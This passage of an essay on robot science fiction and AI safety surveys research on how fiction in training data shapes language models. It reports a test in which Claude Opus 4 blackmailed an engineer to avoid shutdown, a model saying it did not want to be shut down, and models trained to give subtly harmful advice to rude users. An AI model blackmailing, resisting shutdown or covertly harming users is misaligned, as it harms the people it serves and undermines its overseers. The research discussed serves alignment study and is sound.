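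These criticisms fit the early robot stories well. A robot that carries castings safely for thirty years makes a poor story, and Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" is a rare story about a dangerous machine that sits on a table. The shortage of different voices is also severe, since most anthologized robot stories came from John W. Campbell's magazine. Still, Avin allows that the harm may be limited, because experts have also predicted the future of AI badly. He also values fiction for broadening people's horizons and raising hard ethical questions.

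The objection rules out treating a story as a forecast, but a story can also contain an argument that readers can check for themselves. Calvin's reasoning about the dropped weight would be just as sound in an engineer's memo. Readers can also read Sheckley's list of what the watchbirds must prevent as a specification and find the fault in it. *R.U.R.* has no such argument about how robots come to rebel, because readers can't check what Dr Gall's alterations would do.

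Defenders of the stories also say that fiction lets people rehearse a failure before it happens. A reader of "Little Lost Robot" can harmlessly make Calvin's mistakes along with her. Avin prefers role-play for this purpose, and his survey led to a role-playing exercise about the future of AI called *Intelligence Rising*. Role-play has the advantage that somebody else chooses the opposing moves. Asimov controlled both Calvin and Nestor 10, and he let Calvin win by a fraction of a second. Someone who rehearsed only with *I, Robot* might expect a clever person to always work out the answer in time.

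### Do the Laws make the problem look solved?

Some critics complain more narrowly that the Three Laws make people think robot safety is a matter of installing the right rules. There is some evidence for this. A researcher in Robin Murphy's anecdote credited a robot with meeting the First Law when it was only avoiding heat. In their survey of catastrophic risks, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues answered the question of why AI systems can't just follow the Laws, so they evidently expected readers to ask it.

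Asimov's defenders reply that his plots are about the Laws going wrong. That is true, but many people know the Laws without having read the stories. The three rules are short, and people can easily quote them without the plots in which they fail, such as those involving a casual order, a government contract and a poisoned drink. Asimov also encouraged overconfidence in the Laws by comparing them to the safety features of ordinary tools and by never testing George Weston's assurances in "Robbie" that the robot is safe. The stories are a good corrective to that overconfidence, but only for people who read past "Robbie", the first one.

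### The stories as training data

AI companies train language models on text that includes science fiction and discussions of it. A model first learns to predict what comes next in a text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that to predict accurately, a model has to learn to simulate the characters in the text, including "sci-fi robots". Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to play one particular character, a helpful assistant. If post-training leaves gaps, the model may fall back on what it has learned about how AIs behave in stories.

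Anthropic suspects that science fiction influenced how its own models behaved. In a fictional test scenario, a model learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer technical account, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and had "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

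Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. The models misbehaved less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

A news report on this work was headlined *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. Silicon Canals (2026) later corrected its own article, which had presented science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail rather than the researchers' preferred hypothesis. The correction was justified, because good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. To test whether science fiction was the cause, researchers need to change what a model is trained on from the start.

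### An experiment with hostile AI in the training data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most writing about AI, and about fictional villains such as HAL, filtered out. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents in which AIs behave badly, or in which they consider doing harm and decide against it. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

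The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good action and a harmful one in thousands of situations. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the result on the first set after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

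| What the model read | First set | Second set | First set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

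Writing about hostile AI can worsen a model's choices, but the effect depends heavily on when the model is trained on it. The model trained on such writing throughout did no worse than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. After post-training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, though they can't fully explain the result. The model trained on similar material at the end did clearly worse than guessing, and some of the damage remained after post-training.

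Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, so deleting every killer-robot story from the training data would be a poor remedy, even if it were practical. It would also remove much useful writing about how machines fail.

One reason for caution is that the models were far smaller than leading systems, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another is that choosing an answer in a quiz is different from acting. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also did not test science fiction separately. The added documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as fiction, and the filter removed AI safety research along with documents about HAL. Any effect could therefore come from safety researchers' warnings as much as from stories like Čapek's.

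Tice and colleagues tried fiction by itself, but only stories with good AIs. They had older books rewritten to include a friendly AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the factual-sounding documents, perhaps because so much of their text was scenery and plot, or because the documents resembled the test questions more closely. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it used larger models and stories that explained an AI's reasons for its choices. Neither group trained a model on hostile-robot fiction alone, so the effect of the old robot stories is still unknown.

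### Which characters does a model copy?

A model can also learn bad behaviour from stories with no robots in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the helper is insulted and responds with friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

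In another experiment, the researchers gave each kind of character an odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows, to see which characters a model would copy. It picked up a habit from helpful characters about 50 per cent of the time, but from dismissive ones only about 10 per cent of the time. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people. *Story Imprinting* also cites earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who traced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down to its training text. One of the most influential passages was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

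These stories were artificial and made up most or all of the extra training, whereas a real model is trained on fiction mixed with everything else. In one version of the experiment, mixing in ordinary text made the effect much weaker. It is also hard to judge from outside how closely a character resembles the model. The model copied characters who had mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities more than twice as often as otherwise identical characters whose mugs and sweatshirts came from less famous universities.

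If the finding holds for ordinary fiction, helpful robots may be a worse influence than the most violent ones. Hamilton's 300-foot giants have almost nothing in common with an AI assistant. Williamson's humanoids are polite, attentive and eager to help, even when they explain why nobody may keep a kitchen knife. A model that copies the characters it resembles would be more likely to copy the humanoids than the giants, though nobody has yet tested this.
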